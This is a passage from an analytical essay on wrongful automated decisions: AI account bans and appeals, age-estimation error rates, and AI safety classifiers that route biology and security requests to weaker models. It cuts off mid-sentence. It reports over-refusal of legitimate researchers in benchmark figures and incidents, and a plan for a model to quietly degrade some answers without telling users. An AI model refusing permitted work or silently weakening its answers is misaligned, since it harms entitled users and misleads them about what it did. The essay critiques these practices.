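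The lower figure is probably closer to the truth if most of the banned accounts were mass-produced fakes whose owners simply made new ones. But some innocent people must have given up or never learned that they could appeal. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, its banned users have to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. Users of its consumer plans who are banned for misuse can also log in to export their data, which many people banned by Meta would have wanted to do.

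Bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but reversals rose about 25-fold. At the previous overturn rate, Anthropic would have reversed about 13,000 bans, roughly 29,000 fewer than it did. The totals don't show the reason for the difference. Anthropic's systems may have started to ban more legitimate users, or its reviewers may have become more thorough or more lenient. A single fault could also have caused thousands of wrongful bans that Anthropic then reversed together, as happened at Discord. Some of the reversals may also concern bans from 2025.

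Comparisons with the two earliest periods are weaker still, because the updates for those periods mention only violations of Anthropic's usage policy, while later ones also mention its terms of service and its rules on where people may use Claude. For example, the company bans accounts created from unsupported locations. Someone who signed up while travelling might have a good explanation, but the figures don't show how many bans were of this kind.

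### What a random re-review would add

Anthropic could estimate how many bans were wrong by rechecking a random sample of all its bans, including those no one appealed. Amsterdam planned a similar random check of welfare applications.

Suppose Anthropic rechecked 2,000 of the 11.4 million bans and found that 20, or 1%, were wrong. The true share would probably be between 0.6% and 1.5%, or about 70,000 to 170,000 accounts. That is a much narrower range than 42,000 to 1.2 million. At ten minutes per case, the work would take about 330 hours, which is little compared with handling the 398,000 appeals the company received.

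However, the reviewers would have to be very accurate. If 1% of bans are wrong and reviewers mistakenly clear 2% of real violators, they will report that about 3% of bans are wrong, and most of those apparent errors will be the reviewers' own mistakes. A second person could recheck every case the first one cleared, without knowing why the first had cleared it. If the two make mistakes independently, this would bring the estimate back to about 1%.

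One sample from all bans might also contain very few real people. If 95% of the banned accounts were mass-produced, only about 100 of the 2,000 sampled accounts would belong to anyone else. Anthropic could draw a separate sample of accounts that had paid or been active for months and ask some of those users for an explanation, because a reviewer who sees only the records that misled the classifier may well make the same mistake.

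The Digital Services Act already requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Regulators could ask platforms to base those indicators on random samples and report results separately for removed posts and suspended accounts.

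## Adults mistaken for children by age estimation

An adult whom a system mistakes for a child only has to prove a date of birth, whereas a user banned for hate speech has to argue about what a post meant. Proving it usually means giving a company an identity document or a photograph of one's face, though, and some adults have no document.

Australia's government tested the available methods of checking users' ages before it restricted children's social media accounts. *Albanese Government releases age assurance technology trial findings* describes three of them. Verification matches a user with a document, estimation uses physical features such as the face or hand movements, and inference uses existing information about the user. For face estimation, developers train a neural network on photographs of people whose ages they know, then use it to estimate the age of a new face. A model based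 on behaviour uses habits more common among teenagers, such as being online at certain times of day. Both rely on proxies for age, so they can mistake adults who look young or keep a teenager's hours for children.

### How a buffer works

Suppose a website has to keep out under-18s, and its age estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of three years. About two thirds of the estimates fall within three years of the true age. If the website admits everyone it estimates to be 18 or over, a 20-year-old fails when the estimate is more than two years too low, which happens 25% of the time. A 17-year-old passes when the estimate is at least a year too high, which happens 37% of the time.

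A buffer, which is a form of the reject option, raises the estimated age needed to pass but lets people who fall below it prove their age another way. Under a policy called Challenge-25, people who seem to be 25 or over pass, and everyone else has to show further proof. Only 0.4% of 17-year-olds pass on their face alone, but almost every young adult has to show further proof, including 95% of 20-year-olds.

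The table assumes that 5% of adults can't or won't provide the further proof.

| Rule | 17-year-olds who pass on their face | 20-year-olds asked for proof, per 1,000 | 20-year-olds refused, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut at 18, no other proof accepted | 37% | 0 | 252 |
| Cut at 18, other proof accepted | 37% | 252 | 13 |
| Buffer up to 25, other proof accepted | 0.4% | 952 | 48 |

Accepting other proof of age spares most adults from refusal. The buffer keeps 17-year-olds out, but compared with a cutoff at 18 that also accepts documents, it leads to questioning nearly four times as many 20-year-olds and refusing more of them. For a 20-year-old with no document, the buffer raises the chance of refusal from 25% to 95%. For a 30-year-old with no document, the chance under the buffer is still about 5%.

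### What NIST measured

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses large sets of official photographs to test software that estimates age from faces. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024; results last updated August 2025) reports that the lowest average error on one set of visa photographs fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 2.6 years. NIST (2026) counts a child who passes as a false positive, because its test is meant to identify adults. In a system designed to detect children, a false positive is an adult mistaken for a child.

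These are some of the Challenge-25 results for photographs taken in American immigration offices:

| Developer of the algorithm | 17-year-olds who passed | 20-year-olds asked for proof | All adults aged 18 to 71 asked for proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 1.9% | 90% | 14.0% |
| Regula | 2.4% | 88% | 12.6% |
| Yoti | 6.7% | 76% | 9.2% |
| Viante | 37.3% | 31% | 3.6% |

Viante's algorithm challenged the fewest adults, but it passed more than a third of 17-year-olds. This trade-off explains only part of the difference between algorithms, because some are worse on both measures. Youverse's passed 9.6% of 17-year-olds and challenged 14.4% of adults, while Regula's had lower rates of both errors.

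The last column understates the burden on the people who bear it. Regula's 12.6% is about what NIST would have found if the algorithm had challenged every adult under 25 and nobody older. Raising the challenge age to 28 would cut the share of 17-year-olds who pass from 2.4% to 0.5%, but raise the share of adults asked for proof to 19%.

Regula's errors for people aged 18 to 24 were about as large overall as those in the three-year example, but six times as many 17-year-olds passed as the example predicts. Part of the difference may come from how NIST weighted the groups, but large overestimates are probably more common than a normal curve suggests. Average error is a poor guide to how many people a system misclassifies at a threshold. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) tested a system at an eligibility age of 60. The system's average error was only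 2.94 years, but its false rejection rate was 21.4%, and still 11.0% with a margin around the limit.

More recent software may do slightly better. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest Challenge-25 false positive rate in NIST's May 2026 results was 1.7%, give or take a percentage point, and that gaps between demographic groups were narrowing.

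### Trying again with the same face

NIST also ran the algorithms on almost 2,000 self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina took between 2001 and 2023, always holding the camera the same way. The estimates varied from day to day, and nearly all were too high, often by around five years. NIST doesn't know why. In a separate one-minute video, smiling, frowning and talking also changed the estimates.

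An adult who fails because of a bad photo can take another one. But if the software consistently underestimates someone's age by five years, a second attempt will probably fail too. Unlimited attempts would also let children keep trying until one estimate was high enough.

Photographs taken at home are likely to be worse than those from an immigration office. When NIST switched to webcam pictures from border crossings, the share of girls aged 14 to 17 who passed one of Incode's algorithms at Challenge-25 rose from 3.3% to 17.7%. For one of Idemia's, it rose only from 1.2% to 1.5%. Because the effect varies so much between algorithms, an operator needs to test its own software on the kind of pictures its users will send.

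### Sex, ancestry and skin tone

With Cognitec's algorithm, 14% of 18-year-old women born in West Africa passed Challenge-25 without further proof, compared with 0.4% of 18-year-old men born in Eastern Europe, so nearly all of those men would have to show a document. Overestimating a group's ages means fewer of its adults need to show a document, but it also lets more of its children pass. Among 17-year-olds, 9% of the West African girls passed and none of the East European boys did.

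Which groups are misjudged most often depends on the software. An older Dermalog algorithm passed 31% of 17-year-old girls from Eastern Europe but only 7% of those from West Africa. Most algorithms passed more underage girls than boys, which suggests that young men face more unnecessary checks. Biometric Update reports that a new Entrust algorithm wrongly classed 12.8% of men and 6.0% of women as too young, which fits this pattern. Both rates were among the lowest so far.

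NIST groups people by region of birth and doesn't measure skin tone. Hanaoka and colleagues explain that the usual scale of skin types describes how easily people burn in the sun, and that lighting and camera settings distort skin colour in photographs. They add that software can also respond to features such as cheekbones and eyebrows.

Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 companies, and its *Part A* concluded that such systems can be "private, robust and effective". *Part D* (2025) added that operators must configure age estimation for its context. The final report found no significant evidence that error rates differed between skin tones. But the Guardian analysed the trial's data and found the software less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement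 on bias called into question in data analysis*. Both findings could be right, because people with similar skin tones can have different ancestry and facial features.

### Australia's under-16 rule

Since December 2025, Australia has required platforms including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube to bar under-16s from having accounts, according to The News International's *Australia’s under-16 social media ban fails first age checks* (2026). Enforcing this rule can also burden adults. If a platform's age estimates had the same three-year errors, and it used a seven-year buffer by asking everyone who looked under 23 for further proof, it would pass only 0.4% of 15-year-olds but ask 95% of 18-year-olds for proof. It would also ask 99% of 16-year-olds, who may lawfully have an account but are often too young for a driving licence.

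Most platforms have been less strict at sign-up. KJR, a firm that had advised the government on the rule, opened 50 accounts with a declared age of 16. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Australia’s under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* that nine of the ten platforms never asked for proof of age, and The News International (2026) reports in *Can Australia's under-16 social media ban really work?* that none asked during sign-up. This is strong evidence that a child can open an account by lying about a birth date, but weaker evidence about enforcement as a whole, since a platform could still infer a user's age later from behaviour.

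Stanciuc's *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (2026) reports that 85% of Australians aged 12 to 15 were still using social media six months after the under-16 ban began. Kampmark's *Adding to failure* (2026) describes the study as covering 408 children aged 12 to 17 and gives the figure as over 85% of participants. If that figure includes the 16- and 17-year-olds, some of the use it counts was lawful. The children also reported their own use, and some may have watched videos without an account, which the ban allows. iTnews' *Social media firms urge caution on early Australia under-16 ban data* reported in August that platforms had urged caution about the early data while the government considered tougher powers and penalties.

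These studies counted children who got through but didn't measure how many people over 16 lost an account or failed a check. That number could still be small if platforms rarely ask for proof. Tougher penalties would give platforms a reason to ask more often and to use wider buffers. If the government measures success only by how many children remain, it won't notice the adults and older teenagers who are shut out as a result.

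### ChatGPT's restrictive default

OpenAI began introducing age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long an account has existed, when the user is usually active, how use changes over time and what age the user gave. The current help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user discusses. A teacher who opens a new account to prepare homework might easily resemble a pupil.

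Users who seem to be under 18, or whose age OpenAI isn't confident about, get a version of ChatGPT with less graphic violence, no sexual or romantic role play, and more caution on subjects such as dieting. HM Revenue & Customs also acted before asking when it suspended child benefit, but a family could lose its income. A ChatGPT user keeps the account and most of its features. The restrictions can still matter to an adult who wants help with a violent novel or a frank conversation about sex.

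Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and that the model confidently identifies 90 of them but also mistakes 45 of the 900 adults for teenagers. A third of the people in the teenage version would be adults. Now suppose that restricting uncertain cases by default raises the totals to 97 teenagers and 135 adults. More than half the people in the teenage version would then be adults, and OpenAI would have restricted 90 more adults to protect seven more teenagers. That is worth doing if leaving a teenager unprotected is at least 13 times as bad as restricting an adult. A quick way for adults to lift the restriction, like a bank's card check, makes the default easier to defend.

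Neither OpenAI page gives an error rate, so outsiders can't tell how realistic these invented figures are. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults stuck in the teenage version. Many objected less to the extra step than to handing over more personal details because a chatbot had misjudged their age. Engadget's *OpenAI is launching age prediction for ChatGPT accounts* notes that similar tools had recently made high-profile errors on other platforms. OpenAI has a commercial reason to avoid restricting adults by mistake, because it shows no advertisements in the teenage version.

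When OpenAI moves users out of the adult version, it sends them an email and a prompt. They can verify their age through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. OpenAI doesn't tell them which habit made them look young, but they don't need to know, since proof of age is enough whatever the habit was.

In January, OpenAI promised that wrongly restricted users would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access with a selfie, but according to its current help page, verification isn't available to every account. Users moved out of the adult version can verify at any time, while others have to check whether their account is eligible. A fault in the mobile app has also been showing the option to users who can't use it.

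### The privacy cost of proving one's age

Estimating age from a face can be fairly private, because the software doesn't need to know who the person is and the operator can delete the photograph as soon as it has an answer. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) rates estimation as more inclusive than document checks, though it warns of bias linked to gender, skin colour or facial deformities, and says that age rules encourage companies to analyse people's biometric data. With a buffer, the privacy advantage goes mainly to older adults, because most 20-year-olds must also show a passport after the face check.

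Persona deletes selfies and documents within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. This limits the damage from a leak or misuse, but users still have to trust a company they didn't choose. Anyone who verifies their age is exempt from further age prediction, so users who don't want a model to analyze their habits can avoid this by providing a selfie or a document, if their account is eligible. Otherwise they can email an objection.

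A selfie may be enough to verify the age of an adult who has no identity document, unless that adult looks young. Otherwise, Persona accepts passports, driving licences, residency permits and work permits, which must be valid and show a name, date of birth and photograph. An expired passport is still good evidence that its owner is an adult, because the owner's date of birth doesn't change. Accepting expired passports would help some people, provided the company could still check that the documents were genuine.

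Other kinds of proof help only some adults who lack identity documents. Hanaoka and colleagues list payment cards that only adults can hold as one form of proof, but banks check identity too, so people without documents often have no card either. Software can estimate age more accurately when it has an earlier photograph taken at a known age, as Hanaoka (2025) reports in *FATE*, but someone must have established that age and kept the picture. A trusted phone could store the result of one check and send each website only a confirmation that the phone's owner is over 18. People would not have to show a passport repeatedly, but they would still need one for the first check.

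Child protection can justify a wide buffer above the age limit when a mistake restricts an adult's chatbot for a few days. The justification is weaker when an adult without documents loses every social media account, because that person can't correct the mistake. The operator should offer such people a way to prove their age that doesn't depend on documents or appearance, such as a statement from a doctor or social worker who knows them. Some teenagers would abuse this option, so it would need its own checks, but the operator could reserve it for people who had failed the other routes.

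## Biologists and security researchers blocked by AI safeguards

No document shows why someone is asking an AI model about a virus, so the companies with the strongest models restrict some subjects for almost everyone, even when they believe a request is harmless. Anthropic went unusually far when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, sending nearly all biology requests to a weaker model. The users affected kept their accounts and usually got an answer, but biologists, who had much to gain from the new model, couldn't use it for their work.

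### How a classifier screens a request

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks each request to the main model, and the model's output, for restricted content. Its developers write rules about which content to allow, then train it on examples that follow those rules. If the classifier finds restricted content, the system usually passes the request to a less capable model, a step Anthropic calls a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, biology requests currently fall back to Opus 5, and requests about offensive hacking techniques to the older Opus 4.8.

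The classifier checks everything the model reads, including files, web search results and the model's memory of earlier conversations. So text the user did not write can trigger a fallback. A lawyer might trigger one by uploading a long case file without knowing that it contains a toxicology report.

Even a classifier that understands a request perfectly may be unable to tell whether it is dangerous. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which either a programmer trying to fix the code or an attacker trying to break in might ask. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the same problem in biology. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against, and the developers of the blood pressure drug captopril worked from toxic parts of snake venom.

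The wording of a request is thus weak evidence of its purpose, and a better classifier can't supply the missing facts about the person who wrote it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares GPT-5.5's responses to the same request under two levels of access. When asked to demonstrate a publicly known software flaw, the model refused an ordinary user but did the work for a vetted security professional.

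### The safety margin

Anthropic distinguishes between harmful, benign, and "dual-use" requests, the last of which could serve either purpose. It wants Fable's classifiers to block all harmful requests and most dual-use ones. Because classifiers miss some of these, Anthropic adds what it calls a "safety margin" by having them also block requests that look similar but are very likely benign. A wider margin catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more innocent people.

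Anthropic built a much larger safety margin into Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards than into those of any earlier model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company has adjusted the safeguards several times since.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches | Nearly all biology requests and many security requests fall back |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns after a suspension, with a stricter cyber classifier | More fallbacks during ordinary coding and debugging |
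| August | New biology rules and a retrained classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Strong biology and cyber safeguards remain |

The July change is the hardest to justify. The US government had imposed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way past its safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew the model for everyone. Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that they could do what the report described, which it considered routine defensive work. It trained a stricter classifier anyway, and acknowledged that this would flag more harmless requests. Judging by those tests, the stricter classifier added little protection, though Anthropic may have needed it to make the model available again.

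At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate could be that low even if biologists were blocked entirely. For example, if 3% of sessions concerned biology, and the safeguards triggered in all of those and in 1% of other sessions, the overall rate would be about 4%.

### What an 85% cut in fallbacks measures

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe benign uses in more detail, took advice from internal and outside experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Students, doctors and patients who want help with lab results should notice the difference. However, Fable still sends virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

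A drop in fallbacks doesn't give the false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate requests that still fall back. Suppose 850 of 1,000 biology requests come from patients and students, 149 from researchers and one from someone planning an attack. The launch classifier stops all 1,000. The new one stops only the researchers and the attacker, an 85% cut. Its false positive rate is zero for patients and students but 100% for researchers. Over all legitimate requests the rate is about 15%, and 149 of the 150 remaining fallbacks are false positives. A classifier that missed the attacker and stopped one patient instead would also produce an 85% cut. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" stops harmful and dual-use content, which is reassuring but doesn't show how often it does.

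Anthropic and a vaccine researcher would count a classifier's errors differently. Anthropic defines a false positive as the classifier firing on content outside the restricted subjects. Virology is a restricted subject, so blocking the researcher is correct by that definition, but the researcher would call it an error because the work has a legitimate purpose. Training the classifier further can't settle this, because they disagree about the rule it enforces.

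Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later described the 85% more narrowly, as a drop in how often the classifier fires on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. That is a change in the false positive rate, so the new rate depends on the starting one. If the launch classifier stopped nearly all such requests, about 15% of them would still fall back.

Anthropic reports that its newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, and attributes this partly to a decision to let people use Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities. Because some of the improvement came from allowing more, the figure doesn't show how much better the classifier became at telling permitted requests from prohibited ones, though programmers who had been blocked benefit either way.

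### What independent testers recorded

Organisations that test AI models provide some of the best outside evidence because they have a legitimate reason for their questions, so every refusal they record is a false positive if judged by purpose. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collected the results they obtained before Anthropic suspended the model in June.

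Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals also scored the model twice, once with the weaker model's answers included and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, so someone choosing a model by that score would have seen almost no sign of the refusals. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, so Fable must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions.

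A third test, Agents' Last Exam, gives models long tasks. Its evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those in which the weaker model took over, though the difference may partly be because the second group of tasks was harder. The 35% figure is somewhat uncertain, because the published combined pass rate of 22.0% would imply that the weaker model took over in only about 15% of tasks.

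These results predate the August update and come from exam questions, which are more specialised than most people's requests. A later, more direct comparison involves Mythos, a version of the same model with looser safeguards that Anthropic offers to vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of difficult computing tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to its cyber safeguards. paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that none of the 66 tasks was about cybersecurity.

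paddo calls the gap real because each score has a standard error of about two points. But with errors of that size in both scores, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 14. Anthropic also says that the safeguards responsible were an earlier, less precise version, so the current loss may be smaller.

### The argument from catastrophic misuse

Anthropic defends the block by arguing that the worst mistake would do enormous harm. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. The company also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active chemical and biological weapons programmes. It says that without a very broad block, it would have had to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

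A threshold based on the relative harm of each error supports this reasoning if the harm from misuse really is that large. If helping one weapon-maker does a million times as much harm as giving a legitimate user a weaker answer, a system should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being malicious. In that case, a very high false discovery rate doesn't prove that Anthropic designed the safeguard badly. Anthropic's case is also stronger because the safeguard falls back to a weaker answer, which harms most users less than a refusal would.

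However, the same formula could justify blocking almost any subject if someone imagines a large enough catastrophe. The case for a block depends on how much additional harm it prevents, which is little if an attacker can get the same help from the fallback model or a competitor. The harm to legitimate users can also be much greater than a slightly worse answer, and if a block delays the development of a treatment, it harms patients as well.

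In cybersecurity, blocking a legitimate user can help attackers, since defenders need to find a weakness before somebody exploits it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. AppSec Santa (2026) describes Claude refusing to help analyse a worm that attacked users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The security researcher Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being blocked after asking about new configuration options in git, a program for managing code. Both incidents involved earlier Claude safeguards and neither shows how often such blocks happen, but Helton's shows that a safety margin can extend to ordinary programming questions.

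The argument from catastrophic risk seems stronger for biology than for cybersecurity. One successful biological attack could kill a great many people, whereas Anthropic's own July tests showed that weaker models could already do some of the cybersecurity tasks it was blocking.

### Silent and visible restrictions

Anthropic told Fable 5's users whenever it switched models for biology and cybersecurity requests. At first, however, Fable 5 was to restrict some requests about building advanced AI without telling the user, according to a passage in its 319-page safety document reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that a less capable model took over these requests, but *Behold Mythos!* says that Fable 5 degraded its own responses.

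Researchers protested, and on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic said it would make these fallbacks visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction and defended it, saying that its terms forbid using the model to create competing AI systems and that foreign adversaries could use it to catch up with American chips and software. This defence did not address the objection of critics such as Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai. Howard argued that a company worried about AI improving itself should stop using its own best model for such work and give everyone else access.

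An adversary can learn something about what the system detects from each notice, so AI companies have the same reason to stay silent as a bank that suspects money laundering. But users can't object to a restriction they don't know about. A researcher might also mistake the weaker answer for the best the model can do and abandon a good idea, or publish a false measurement of the model's abilities.

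OpenAI had a similar gap in notifying users in early 2026, when it began rerouting suspicious requests in its programming tool Codex to an older model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, only a test version of one Codex program showed users a notice at first, and the others were due to add one within days.

A notice can also be easy to miss. During the June tests, Claude Code recorded model switches in a separate log, so evaluators had to search for them. Anthropic's apps now show users a notice and label each answer with the model that wrote it. After a switch, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back.

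### Paying for a blocked request

Anthropic charges for requests that its classifiers stop before the model writes anything if they involve biology, advanced AI development or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its output). It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests stopped at that stage. If a classifier interrupts an answer partway through, the user pays for the request and the unfinished answer, whatever the subject. The user also pays for any answer from the fallback model, minus a credit for some of the repeated processing.

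Anthropic says the charges disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it chose the categories with the lowest false positive rates. But if it calculates those rates using its own definition of a false positive, a virologist's blocked request counts as a correct decision, so the virologist would be charged for the refusal and the error rate would not include it.

### What trusted access requires and unlocks

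OpenAI and Anthropic both run trusted access programmes, which loosen safeguards for users whose identity and purpose they have checked. Helton compares these programmes to the identity checks banks run before opening an account. OpenAI introduced its current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). In October, Anthropic replaced its single level of cyber access with three, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*. Some of the tiers cover penetration testing, in which specialists, with the owner's permission, attack a system to find its weaknesses.

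| Programme | Who can apply | Proof required | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, life sciences | Life science organisations | Verification of the organisation | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards suited to professional research |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Photo ID or business details, a description of the work, secure accounts | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities |
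| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | The above, plus evidence such as accreditation, certified testers or past reports | Penetration testing and the development of attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems; review with the US government | Tests of systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Identity or business check; individuals also need a physical security key | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some models |
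| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification | Specialist cyber models and fewer refusals on general ones |

Approval doesn't remove every safeguard, and both companies warn that some legitimate work will still be refused. Anthropic's cyber programme covers an organisation's own systems by default. A firm needs a second approval to use Claude on a customer's systems.

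Anthropic makes some allowance for organisations with unusual records. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can still qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and supplies evidence of recent work. A firm registered more recently can't qualify this way, however skilled its staff are.

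The life sciences programme has been slower to open. Anthropic designed it with the US government, and at the start of September Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Even scientists who received discounted plans from Anthropic in August had to use Opus models if they worked in biology or chemistry. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described both programmes as "recently expanded".

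### Challenging a refusal

Users can report a wrongful fallback to Anthropic, which uses the reports to narrow its safeguards. This may help later users, but the person who reports the fallback still doesn't get an answer from Fable. Anthropic also considers "account trust signals" when it tries to reduce false positives, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. That should help established customers more than new ones.

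If Anthropic rejects an application to the cyber programme, the applicant can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though Red Team decisions currently take longer. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists general grounds for refusal, including the applicant's line of work, its legal environment and whether its main customers are military, intelligence or police agencies. An applicant can do little about its country's laws, though it can provide documents if its identity is in doubt.

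OpenAI offers rejected individuals less help. It says its support staff can't override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. The applicant may get another attempt but might not know what to change.

OpenAI also removed some people's Daybreak Blue access because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of success. By contrast, when Discord found that a bug had banned thousands of people, it restored the accounts itself. OpenAI may have had reason for caution if the fault let unqualified people through, but qualified people still have to reapply because of OpenAI's error.

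If a developer's API traffic passes a threshold for suspicious activity, OpenAI can suspend their access to the affected models while it reviews the case. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the suspension may cover a whole organisation if the organisation doesn't give each of its users a separate identifier. One employee's legitimate security test could then interrupt the work of many colleagues. A developer can ask support to restore access before the seven-day suspension ends.

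### How independent researchers fare

Both companies offer individuals trusted access for defensive work, but only organisations can apply for the tiers that cover penetration testing. This puts a freelance tester with a signed client contract in a worse position than an employee doing the same test for a firm. The companies have some reason for this rule, since an organisation can supervise its staff and has more to lose if they misuse the model. But the rule uses employment as a proxy for trustworthiness, and many capable security researchers work alone.

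Individual applicants report mixed experiences. Anthropic approved Helton a few days after he applied in April. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, another applicant says OpenAI rejected them after they passed the identity check run by Persona, the company that also checks ages for ChatGPT. Support staff said they couldn't find out what was wrong. The applicant added that Anthropic had verified them instantly. A second person reports a similar experience in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*. These complaints don't show how often verification fails, since people who pass have little reason to post, but they are consistent with OpenAI's own account of what its support staff can't do.

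The security requirements are harder on individuals too. To keep Daybreak Blue, they need a paid plan, a physical security key and an account setting that disables passwords and ordinary email recovery. Someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently. These rules make it harder for a thief to take over an account with special access. Organisations go through a separate process that includes a business check by Persona, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

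The two companies differ more on their newest models. OpenAI gives Daybreak Blue users fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but on GPT-6.2 Astra they face the same safeguards as the general public. Only Daybreak Red loosens that model's safeguards, and individuals can't apply for it. OpenAI is working to extend Blue to the original Astra. Anthropic's Defense Access already includes Mythos 5.2, so an independent researcher can analyse malware with the same underlying model that approved companies use.

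Independent biologists have no equivalent, because the life sciences programme is for verified organisations. Anthropic has also added Fable-style biology safeguards to Opus 5.5, so it sends dual-use questions to Opus 5. A virologist without an institution is therefore limited to Opus 5 for these questions, even when they concern published work on a vaccine.

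## What experiments show about human review and appeals

Reaching a person is little use if that person can't change the decision, as with OpenAI's support staff. Reviewers who can change it may still repeat the software's mistake. Researchers can rarely tell from records of real cases how often this happens because, as in Michigan, the cases people handle may differ from those the software handles alone.

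### Child-welfare screeners who saw the wrong score

Researchers got better evidence from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff there decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used administrative records to score a family's risk from 1 to 20. If a child seemed very likely to end up in care, the tool labelled the case "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

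The fault made some database queries return zeros, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculates the correct scores and compares them with staff decisions on 11,802 reports.

| Cases | Share that staff sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| All cases labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Cases wrongly labelled mandatory | 57% |
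| Cases that deserved the label, whatever staff saw | 71% |
| Shown a score of 11–15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Shown a score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

Staff were good at catching cases the tool had scored too low. They investigated cases that deserved the mandatory label about equally often whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. They were worse at protecting families the tool had scored too high. They investigated more than half of the cases wrongly given the mandatory label, and below the top range of scores, they showed no clear tendency to discount inflated scores.

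Staff did pay attention to the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have deserved the label, compared with 71% afterwards. This comparison matters because staff who ignored the tool would also have seemed to correct its errors, since the phone call and the records pointed to the true risk. They apparently treated the score as one piece of evidence among several. They could listen to the caller and look up the same records without the fault, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. People who start the job with the tool in place may find its mistakes harder to spot.

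A "wrong" score here is one the model shouldn't have produced, though it may still have matched the family's actual risk. However, investigators offered services to more than half of the underrated families they visited in the 11–15 range, compared with 15% of the others, so staff had probably noticed real risks.

Reviewers with these rates would make a poor final check on a penalty. Keep the earlier costs of 100 for penalising a legitimate person, 50 for ignoring a violator and 5 for a review. If reviewers uphold 57% of wrong flags and drop 29% of correct ones, the expected cost of a review is

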